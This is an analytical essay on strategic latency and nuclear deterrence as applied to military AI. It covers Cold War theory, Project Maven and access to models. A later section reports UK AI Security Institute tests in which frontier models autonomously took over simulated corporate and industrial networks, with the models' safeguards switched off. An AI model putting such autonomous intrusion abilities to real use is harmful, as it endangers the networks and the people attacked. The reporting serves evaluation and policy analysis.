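# Strategic Latency: How Undeveloped Military Uses of AI Affect Deterrence Between Major Powers

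## Deterrence, stability and the estimation of power

A technology is strategically latent when it could shift the balance of power between states but no state has yet used it that way. Advanced artificial intelligence fits this definition fairly well, since companies build it mainly for commercial customers and armed forces are still working out what it could do for them. Rival governments have to decide how to treat such a capability, and nuclear-armed states make that decision in terms of deterrence. Most of the vocabulary of deterrence dates from the late 1950s and early 1960s, when American analysts argued over whether nuclear weapons had made a great war impossible.

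### What deterrence depends on

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. In Schaub's (2009) account, the adversary compares the expected value of complying with a threat to that of defying it, and the threat succeeds if it makes defiance worth less than compliance. A state can do this by making an attack less likely to succeed (denial) or more painful for the attacker (punishment).

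Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 100, thinks an invasion has a 60 per cent chance of success, and expects the war to cost it 40 whether it wins or loses. The invasion is then worth 60 minus 40, or 20, and if not invading is worth zero, the government invades. Better defences that cut the chance of success to 30 per cent bring the value down to minus 10. A threat of retaliation that instead raises the expected cost from 40 to 70 has the same effect.

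But the invader makes this calculation with its own estimates. If the defences have cut its chance of winning to 30 per cent but it still believes the chance is 60 per cent, it expects invasion to be worth 20 and attacks. Deterrence therefore depends on both a state's capability and what its rival believes about that capability. The rival can underestimate it, as here, or overestimate it, as when a convincing bluff deters an attack. Deterrence also depends on how the potential invader values peace. Japan's leaders in 1941 knew that war with the United States was dangerous but chose it because the alternatives looked worse to them. In the example, a government that values peace at minus 30 will still invade when invasion is worth minus 10.

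Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack while leaving it able to do so. Destroying the rival's weapons may also prevent an attack, but that is force rather than deterrence, and it works or fails for different reasons.

### Striking first and striking second

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. By the late 1950s many eminent people thought that two nuclear arsenals cancelled each other out more or less automatically, which Wohlstetter considered a serious mistake. Weapons on their bases are targets, and a single old-fashioned atomic bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Counting each side's weapons before a war is therefore a poor way to assess deterrence.

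Wohlstetter disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. The claim assumes that the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that each bomber, even in a very strong shelter, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. He then listed what a retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If a force had an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime steps, and the chances were independent, only about a third of its weapons would destroy their targets (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). An enemy can also concentrate on whichever step looks weakest.

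When both sides can overcome all these hurdles, they are mutually vulnerable, because each can devastate the other no matter who fires first. In theory, this keeps the peace. If neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate, no gain from a first strike could justify the retaliation, and neither side has to hurry in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling did more than anyone to spread the idea. The idea also led to the odd conclusion that defending one's own cities against missiles could be dangerous, because a good enough defence would free its owner to attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, says this thinking arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the American-Soviet treaties of 1972 on missile defences and strategic arms.

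The same essay expresses much less confidence that the United States ever settled for mutual vulnerability. Washington had promised to defend its allies and, above all, West Berlin, an enclave deep inside East Germany that it could not hold with conventional forces. A president who accepts that nuclear war would destroy his own country has trouble threatening one to defend a foreign city. In 1961 Schelling himself sent President Kennedy a memo that proposed using a few nuclear weapons as signals of resolve if the Berlin crisis came to war. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that one side would eventually stop signalling and seek the advantages of a full first strike. States may therefore accept mutual vulnerability while still looking for a way out of it, and a new technology can appear to offer one.

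### Stability in a crisis and in an arms race

Mutual vulnerability was supposed to produce strategic stability, but people who use the phrase have never agreed on what it covers. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three usages. The broadest covers harmonious relations among states, and a middle one means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers. The narrowest, which is the one that lets an analyst test a particular weapon or policy, means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for arms that would let it do so. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted something close to this in 1990, when they defined stability as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) considers that definition out of date and wants one that also covers ways to prevent military confrontation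 between nuclear states.

Stability in the narrow sense has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. A crisis is stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Schelling worried that this fear could lead two governments into a war neither wanted. Each knows that striking first would destroy some of the other's weapons, and each knows that the other knows this, so waiting begins to look reckless. Arms-race stability means that the same fear does not drive either side to build more or better weapons.

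Acton treats these as one phenomenon that occurs at different speeds. A state that fears for its nuclear forces, rightly or wrongly, can fire them within minutes. Within hours it can disperse them, as the United States did with some of its bombers in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months it can move weapons it already has. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly, on Acton's account, because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Over years it can build new weapons.

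A state can also fear non-nuclear threats to its nuclear forces. Acton includes precise conventional missiles that could hit those forces before launch, and missile defences that could intercept whatever survived. By that reasoning, AI is also a threat if it helps one side find, disable or intercept the other's forces, or if the other side thinks it does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats confidence in second-strike forces as the main variable, because the more confident a nuclear state is that its forces would survive, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems.

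An old objection to all of this is that wars have political causes, and nobody starts one because of the hardness of a missile silo. Wohlstetter himself came to make a similar argument in 1988, with Stephen Prowse. Acton answers that the advocates of stability claimed only that, if relations had already broken down for some other reason, it would be much better if neither government felt it had to shoot first. That seems right, though it makes the concept more modest than its popularity suggests. A finding that a technology is destabilising means that it would make a bad crisis worse, but does not establish how likely that crisis is.

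### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Fear can also lead a state to attack long before any crisis. Strategists call this a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb but Israel feared it would get one. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, uses "pre-emptive attack" for a strike on an enemy that seems about to attack. Its standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. International law generally accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention.

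The temptation to launch a preventive or pre-emptive attack depends on how much better off the attacker would be than if it let the enemy choose the moment, and on how sure it is that the enemy will attack at all. Waiting is usually better when the advantage is small and the attacker is not very sure. The United States chose deterrence over attack when the Soviet Union was first developing nuclear weapons. The hard cases combine a large advantage from striking now with real doubt about whether the threat will ever arrive. In these cases, prevention demands more of intelligence than pre-emption does, because it requires forecasting what a rival will be able and willing to do in ten years. Pre-emption relies on signs of an imminent attack, which already exist even if the enemy hides them well.

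Writers on AI do not always distinguish preemptive strikes from preventive ones. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a strike on another state's unfinished AI project "preemptive", but it would be preventive in RAND's terms and in the older usage. The difference matters because the case for such a strike rests on a prediction about an AI system that does not exist yet.

### How states estimate a rival's power

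Governments usually judge a rival's strength by counting its forces, watching its tests and exercises, and spying. Physical evidence sometimes helps too. In 1949, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw further evidence.

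In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the first Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. American intelligence concluded that the missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. An official estimate in 1959 projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap". The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the text of a September national intelligence estimate, put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, so the earlier projection had been at least five times too high.

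Physical evidence and secrets obtained by agents corrected the error. The contents list of a June 1961 estimate by the CIA (1961) includes recent test firings, new launch facilities, signs of production, suspected deployment areas, launchers per site and the time needed to bring a site into use. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army and the Navy still recorded separate positions on the programme. In a later history, the CIA (1975) blamed the whole affair on an information gap that agents, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. This counts as a success for the method, even though it took four years to correct a serious misjudgement about large metal objects that need test ranges, factories and launch sites.

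The method works less well when the secret is a design. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had done military analysis during the war, judged that the public could fairly safely ignore the chance of a secret invention changing everything. A few pages later he dismissed as unlikely a report that the Americans had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter pointed out that the report was true and that it invalidated Blackett's calculations.

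Software is nearly all design, so there is no silo to photograph. Its owner can copy it in an afternoon onto computers that look the same from outside whatever they are running. According to the Modern War Institute essay, an equivalent of the paper filters is unlikely to exist for a breakthrough in AI. A state can also misjudge its own software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early periods of hype, when users overestimate how well a technology works, and later periods when they underestimate it.

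### Power that is still potential

The AI systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, digest long documents and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Most of the developers are private firms in the United States and China, including the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs, by contrast, worked for governments and in isolation. Frontier models improved quickly through 2025 and 2026, sometimes where rivals did not expect it. In early 2025, DeepSeek shocked American observers with strong models built at unexpectedly low cost. According to the Modern War Institute essay, assessments of how far and how soon the technology will improve shift almost monthly.

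The most extreme of those forecasts is of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks. Katzke and Futerman think it may become possible in the coming years. They note that in 2024 a commission advising the U.S. Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, a less extreme goal. Others expect powerful AI to change the balance among states slowly, over decades, as electricity did. Nobody can settle the disagreement by inspecting a weapon, because none has been built and none may ever be.

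Cold War deterrence involved a lot of uncertainty, but most of it was about forces that existed or were in production. With an undeveloped military use of AI, a rival can only estimate how strong the other side could become, how soon, and whether there would be any warning. What happens to deterrence between nuclear-armed states when much of each side's power is still potential?

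## What strategic latency means

Zachary Davis, a political scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described strategic latency as a condition in which technologies that could give a military or economic advantage "remain untapped" (*Strategic Latency and World Order*, *Orbis*, 2011). This puzzled him because states compete without a world government to protect them, so one would expect them to acquire every useful weapon, yet they often leave some undeveloped.

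Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory turned the idea into a research project, and the definition began to change. The foreword to its 2014 volume, *Strategic Latency and World Politics*, defined latency as the inherent potential of technologies to shift the military or economic balance of power. That potential might go unexploited, or even unrecognised, until several factors combined to release it. In the next volume, *Strategic Latency*, Davis and Nacht (2018) applied the term to the capacity of most technologies to do both good and harm.

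### Condition, potential and interval

These definitions mix three meanings of latency. Davis began with a condition in which nobody has put the technology to strategic use. The 2014 foreword described the technology's potential to change the balance of power. Writers also use latency for the time that passes before somebody uses the technology. For example, armed forces deployed radar about fifty years after Heinrich Hertz showed in 1887 that metal objects reflect radio waves.

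The term "strategic latency" is clearest when it refers only to the condition of having undeveloped military potential. The time before that potential is used can be called the "latency period." A technology may be unused because it has no military potential, and one with enormous potential may be a month or half a century from use.

The main arguments about AI and deterrence depend on different senses:

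- **Preventive attack.** Rivals must fear the potential and also believe that the latency period leaves them time to act.
- **Sabotage.** This needs a long enough latency period too, since the saboteurs must find and damage a project before it produces anything decisive.
- **Doubt about nuclear retaliation.** This is mostly about potential, such as how well AI could find hidden missiles.
- **Deterrence by unused capability.** The capability must be unused and the latency period short, because a weapon that is twenty years away frightens few people.
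- **Reassurance.** A state has to show that the condition still holds, in other words that it has not already turned its AI to military use.

### What strategic latency is not

Strategic latency is different from dual use, which means having both civilian and military applications, although the 2018 wording makes them sound the same. The two often overlap, but a technology can have one property without the other. Satellite navigation is dual use but no longer latent, because armed forces rely on it every day. Leonardo da Vinci's tank was latent, since it went unbuilt for centuries, but it had no obvious civilian purpose.

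Nuclear latency is a narrower concept. Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in a chapter of the Davis and Nacht volume, defines it as having most or all of what nuclear weapons require without having fully made them, and he treats it as one form of strategic latency. Lindsay, in *Thoughts on LLNL Strategic Latency Report*, recalls a conference that debated many competing definitions of the term. But everyone knows what the finished weapon is, and there is a standard threshold for the material it requires, which has no equivalent in AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, and analysts can estimate how long a given state would need to produce that much. Pilat thinks the most advanced industrial states could make a few crude weapons in under a year, states with moderate capabilities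 might take about five years, and the least advanced might need more than a decade.

Realist scholars, who explain what states do by their pursuit of power and security, have long written about latent power. John Mearsheimer defines it as the wealth and population a state can use to build armed forces. Latent power describes a whole society, whereas strategic latency concerns a particular technology. AI makes this distinction somewhat less clear, because it might also add to a country's latent power by making it richer.

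Technological surprise depends on the observer. Japan's stock of plutonium is a latent capability that surprises nobody. The hijackers of September 2001 surprised the United States with airliners, which had been in plain view for decades. Sometimes a technology's owner fails to see its military value. David Chu, an economist and another contributor to the 2018 volume, reports that in January 1981 the outgoing Carter administration struggled to find a compelling military reason to approve the Global Positioning System. Officials eventually reasoned that the Reagan administration would have a larger defence budget and might as well spend it on something useful.

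### Why potential stays dormant

Davis asks why latent capacity so often stays dormant and what signs show that someone is about to turn it into a weapon. He attributes the dormancy mostly to politics. Only nine countries had nuclear arsenals when he wrote, although scores of countries operated power reactors and even more operated research reactors. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close to building a bomb but stopped. Chemical and biological weapons are easier to make than nuclear ones, yet they too have spread far less than one might expect. Davis lists possible reasons, including cost, doubtful military value, international norms, domestic politics and outside pressure. He does not rank them, but he concludes that access to the technology has not been the main limit.

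He thinks states use their latent capacity above all out of concern for their own security, and that nothing will lead them to build weapons faster than an international environment that makes them feel insecure. Pilat's chapter broadly supports this. Pilat argues that an advanced industrial base is neither necessary nor sufficient for a nuclear weapons programme, and that many capable states abstained because Cold War alliances protected them or because they decided that the bomb would not make them safer.

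A state may also leave a technology unused to stop rivals from copying it. Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore model this in the Davis and Nacht collection. In their model, two states each choose how much of their technological capacity to put into service. In the next period, a state can either innovate, which multiplies its own capacity by a fixed factor, or imitate whatever its rival has put into service.

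Suppose the leader's capacity is 100, the follower's is 60, and innovation multiplies capacity by 1.2. If the leader deploys all 100, the follower can reach 100 by copying but only 72 by innovating, so it copies. The leader meanwhile innovates to 120, and its lead shrinks from 40 to 20. If the leader instead deploys only 72, the follower reaches 72 whether it copies or innovates, and the leader, still innovating to 120, ends 48 ahead. Holding back leaves the leader weaker than it could have been for a period, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the leader values the future and how dangerous the present is.

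In the model, governments control their technology, and each state knows everything about the other but can copy only what the other has put into service. Blanken and Lepore also consider innovation by private firms, which a government may be unable to control or even understand, and conclude that being home to the leading firms can bring large hidden disadvantages. That case is much closer to AI, because a government can hardly hold back a capability that a company is already selling.

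Davis's own examples give another reason to doubt how far his account of restraint applies to AI. He notes that armed forces quickly adopted rockets, radar, communications, computers and every mode of transport. These mostly helped them do existing tasks better. The technologies they left alone were largely weapons of mass effect, many of which carried a stigma. AI for sorting intelligence or planning supplies is closer to the computer than to those weapons, so the long record of restraint over biological weapons is a poor guide to how long governments will leave it unused. That record may be a better guide to uses of AI that many people already find abhorrent.

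### Signs that dormancy is ending

Davis says much less about his second question. He treats attempts to evade export controls as a sign of bad intentions, and his emphasis on insecurity suggests watching for states that have begun to feel less safe. Pilat is more specific about countries like Japan and South Korea, which already have the industry needed to build nuclear weapons. He would look for deliberate decisions to shorten the time needed to build a weapon, related military capabilities and exercises, and new defences, which a country might want in place before it acquires nuclear weapons.

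Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic latency and warning* reports on a meeting where business experts compared market competition with scientific intelligence. They concluded that individuals and connected groups were central to developing latent capabilities, and perhaps more important for spotting potential than deep knowledge of any one technology.

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American intelligence analysts relied almost entirely on technical evidence and paid little attention to Iraqi politics and culture, according to a review by former senior intelligence officers that Wes Spain cites in his chapter for Davis and Nacht. The analysts took scattered pieces of evidence as proof of coherent programmes, then treated those programmes as capabilities. An analyst who infers a military AI programme from a rival's published research and purchases of computer chips could make the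 same mistake.

### Four hard cases

Strategic latency becomes a loose concept if potential alone is enough. Davis counts Leonardo's parachute, tank and submarine among inventions that went unrealised for hundreds of years. But no ruler could have declined to use the tank, since nobody in Leonardo's time had an engine to drive it. If the drawing counts, so does any plausible sketch, and the latency period for almost everything begins centuries ago. It makes more sense to start the period when somebody has a working version. For AI, that excludes a superintelligence that exists only in forecasts, though expectations about it can still influence governments.

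Japan's plutonium fits the definition much better. Japan has the material, advanced industry and a civilian rocket programme, but it has not built a bomb. Davis repeats the common description of Japan as a few turns of a screwdriver away from nuclear weapons, and suspects that it deliberately keeps the option open. Pilat's account implies a longer wait, because he thinks Japan would be unlikely to build an arsenal without dedicated delivery systems, command and control, and preparations to integrate the weapons into its forces. He adds that it might also want effective defences in place. The latency period could therefore be less than a year for a crude device and considerably longer for a force that could deter an adversary.

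Incapacitating agents are drugs that could leave an army or a population senseless or delusional. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to weaponize them and gave up, although Russian special forces used fentanyl against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre in 2002. Davis treats this as a case of restraint and says that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban such agents. That reading is questionable, because the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation. The two countries may instead have given up because the weapons did not work well enough, in which case the weapons lacked the potential that would make them latent.

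Biological weapons raise the same doubt with far more at stake. Many experts regard the spread of biological know-how as a dire threat, but only a handful of states are known to have made such weapons. Spain looks at attacks by groups and individuals, and despite warnings of thousands of deaths, he counts only two known successful uses of biological agents against civilians since the Second World War. In 1984, a cult in Oregon poisoned 751 people with salmonella, none of whom died, and in 2001 the anthrax letters killed five people and injured 17.

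He considers several explanations: the forecasts were wrong, governments acted on them in time, the danger is real but still to come, or something skews the assessments. He thinks government action is at most part of the explanation, and he puts much of the blame on incentives. An official has many ways to excuse a warning that comes to nothing, but none to excuse failing to warn of a successful attack. Analysts also tend to assume that the attacker wants to do harm, and they tend to settle uncertain details in the attacker's favour.

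The most serious problem with the concept is that a dangerous technology people have chosen not to use leaves the same record as one that was never very dangerous, because in both cases nothing happens. Davis attributes this lack of use to restraint, while Spain attributes much the same lack of use to an exaggerated threat. To choose between these explanations, an analyst needs separate evidence of what the technology can do, such as tests, abandoned programmes, or testimony from people who worked on it.

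### How much potential counts as strategic

Other contributors to Davis and Nacht doubted that new technologies deserved so much attention. The editors summarise Pilat as arguing that few if any current technologies can match the nuclear revolution, and say that by this standard AI and cyberattacks would not qualify as true strategic weapons. Pilat's chapter keeps to nuclear latency, so the comparison is best treated as the editors' own. The standard is very high, since it would also exclude radar, which had a strategic effect on the Second World War although it could not destroy a city.

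Chu objects that new technology is not always better. Roadside bombs, an old kind of mine, gave American forces some of their worst trouble in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army had some quite advanced equipment but could not use it well. Chu wants analysts to ask what a rival is trying to achieve and whether its forces have the people and training to do it. On this view, a technology's potential depends on the organisation using it, so an estimate based on the technology alone will often be too high.

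Daniel Tapia-Jimenez offers an actual test in the same volume. He distinguishes four changes that a technology can make in world politics:

1. It changes what states are able to do relative to one another.
2. It changes the means by which they interact, or who takes part.
3. It changes beliefs, either about what is happening in the world or about what is acceptable.
4. It changes the issues that states negotiate over, or creates new ones.

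He argues that a technology that makes at least two of these changes is strategically latent because rivals are less likely to have a reliable countermeasure. (The editors' introduction says two out of five, but the chapter lists four.) His main example is the submarine-launched ballistic missile, which gave states a nuclear force that could survive a first strike and extended deterrence to a new domain, the sea.

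AI easily met this test years ago. Davis's 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* describes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help locate Islamic State fighters. The project changed military capability. It also changed who takes part, by bringing private technology companies into military targeting, although some of them objected. AI was affecting beliefs and negotiations by 2015, when AI researchers were already campaigning against weapons that select targets without human control.

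But the test is too easy to pass, since even the telephone would pass it. Tapia-Jimenez recognises that an effect must be meaningful to count, and that this depends on the states concerned, as when Washington welcomes British warheads and fears North Korean ones. However, he does not say how large the effect has to be. The bigger problem is that the test relies on effects, and a technology that has already produced them is no longer wholly latent. A rival could use the test to establish that AI is strategically important, but not to find out how much of AI's military potential is still unused, which is what the rival most needs to know.

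### Davis on AI in 2019

Davis thought in 2019 that AI had great latent military potential, but he was fairly calm about it. For most purposes he saw it as pattern-recognition software that improved existing systems. He distinguished battlefield effects, such as faster processing of intelligence, from strategic effects that could shift the balance of power between major states. The strategic effects included better missile targeting and better missile defences, which together might make a disarming first strike look possible. He expected AI-supported surveillance to affect stability in Asia and Europe within five to ten years, or between 2024 and 2029.

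He concluded that "the fundamental calculus of deterrence remains steady", for two main reasons. First, rivals would have AI too, so any advantage was likely to be short-lived, and each side would respond with measures such as camouflage, hardened shelters and decoys. Second, a first strike that destroyed all but a few of an enemy's nuclear weapons would still carry catastrophic risks. He allowed for exceptions, chiefly that AI might one day help to track submarines.

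Davis wrote before today's frontier models existed. He reported that most experts thought the narrow tools of the time were a long way from human-like reasoning, and he discussed general AI largely as science fiction. His second reason does not depend on that judgement, since a few surviving warheads are just as destructive however capable the attacker's software is. His first reason is more vulnerable to advances in AI because it assumes that rivals catch up before a leader can turn its advantage into usable military power. Faster progress could make each lead larger or make it end sooner, and the outcome depends partly on how long armed forces take to put a new model to use.

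## From a trained model to a military capability

An AI model becomes a military capability in roughly six steps, some of which overlap. For instance, an officer with an ordinary subscription may be using a model at work before the defence ministry has tested it.

| Step | What can delay it | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model acquires an ability | Too few chips, too little expertise | Copying a published model, or stealing a private one |
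| 2. Somebody tests the model and discovers the ability | Tests that are too easy or stop too early | Tests designed around military tasks |
| 3. The armed forces get access | Security approvals, disputes over terms of use, a shortage of computers | Standing contracts, models that anyone can download |
| 4. Engineers connect the model to data, sensors and weapons | Messy data, old equipment, sensors that do not exist yet | Connections that already serve an earlier model |
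| 5. Commanders adapt doctrine and troops train | Distrust, habit | War, or frequent exercises |
| 6. Enough units use it to matter | Factories, budgets, a shortage of skilled people | Software that costs little to copy |

The sixth step completes fielding, which means giving a capability to forces trained and equipped to use it. The latency period runs from the first step to the sixth, and it varies so much between uses that an average for "military AI" would mean very little.

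### How abilities come to light

Developers do not know in advance everything a new model will be able to do, and what it can do depends partly on how much computing power a user runs it with. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared seven models on simulated network attacks. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used at run time added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. A finished model can therefore have an ability that nobody notices until someone runs it with enough computing power.

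AISI's later tests are the best dated evidence on the first two steps. The institute builds simulated networks and instructs a model to take them over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI tested a newer version of the model a month later, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it did better on both networks.

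AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Designing, building and securing it took five months, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts for Zero Energy.

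| Published | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
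| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

These networks were easier targets than a real enemy's would be. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also saw no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that he still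 thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI describes its December findings as a lower bound on what the models can do in the simulation, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results. This is compatible with Haigh's warning, which is about what happens outside the simulation.

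The speed of the change is harder to dismiss. Less than eight months after a model first completed The Last Ones, a model had a perfect record on a much harder network. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if a good test takes five months to build, the length of task that models can complete could about double before the test is ready.

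Sometimes the developer finds the ability first. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet its Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though AISI's December results support its conclusion. The company went from suspicion to conclusion in 25 days, which is very fast by the standards of military testing.

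### Access

OpenAI initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions. So a company may own a country's most capable model while that country's government has limited use of it.

The United States mostly buys its access to AI models. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its roughly three million staff, beginning with Google's Gemini. Private investors pay for most of the research, which lowers the cost to the Pentagon. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by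 OpenAI.

A supplier can also set conditions on how its model is used, and a dispute over them can cut off an armed force from a model it has already used in an operation. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude model in the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Later that month Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

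Chinese developers have published many of their best models as open weights, so anyone can download them, change them and run them on their own computers. A Chinese military unit can use one without a contract, and the developer cannot take it back. Public evidence of what Chinese units do with these models is weaker than the evidence for American units. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, showed a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's AI, and Chinese military buyers issued purchasing notices that year for systems built on DeepSeek models. The notices show what the buyers wanted, but not how many units have the systems or whether they work.

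Access also requires computers. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring compute mobilization latency, the time from a government's decision to use its country's computing power for a national purpose until that power is available. A country with enormous data centres spread among private owners might take longer to mobilize its computing power than a rival whose computers are fewer but more closely tied to its army.

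### What happened to Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting programme, is the best public example of the later steps. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set it up in April 2017, and by December special operations forces were using its first software on drone video. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. By 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the American government, had taken over much of the project. In early 2024 an official at the military's Central Command confirmed that the software had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven Smart System contract with Palantir, a software firm, to nearly $1.3 billion.

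Both sides in the argument about speed can use this history. The first units had something to try within eight months, but about seven years passed before Maven became an established part of how a major command chose its targets. Pruet and colleagues date the breakthrough in image recognition to 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto showed how much a larger neural network could improve it. Counting from then, the latency period was about twelve years, five of them before Maven started.

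Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an early leader of the project, wanted it to spread AI through the rest of the Defense Department, according to Davis. The department followed with a joint AI centre in June 2018 and a strategy in February 2019. It still faced the ordinary difficulties of getting imagery into a usable form, connecting separate networks, and persuading analysts that the software was worth their time.

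Large language models, which process text and increasingly images, have moved faster. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Claude was reportedly used in a raid in Venezuela a little over three years later. That interval is not comparable to Maven's twelve-year latency period, because a single raid is not use on a scale that matters. But later models will probably be easier to deploy, because most of the work in the fourth step is done for the first one. Engineers have to connect a classified database to its first AI system only once, and can often replace the model behind it with a better one.

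The fifth step has no such shortcut. Many of the senior security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would be the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked a gut belief in it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also notes that armed forces are often cautious about adopting new capabilities. That caution is sometimes wise, because a commander who trusts an unreliable system may be worse off than one who ignores a good one.

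### Cyber operations, intelligence and submarines

Cyber operations come closest to skipping the middle of the sequence, because the model and the target are both software and engineers have fairly little to connect. Running many copies is also cheap. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000. An intelligence agency would still have to choose targets, get into the network, avoid detection and decide when an attack was worth the political risk. It could do those things with people and procedures it already has, so a few months from model to use seems plausible.

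The same applies to defence. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is already trying out frontier models in its own cyber defences, according to the government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. When both sides field models quickly, a cyber advantage is unusually short-lived. Once a defender repairs a flaw, attacks that depend on it stop working, and the NCSC now advises organisations to make such repairs within hours.

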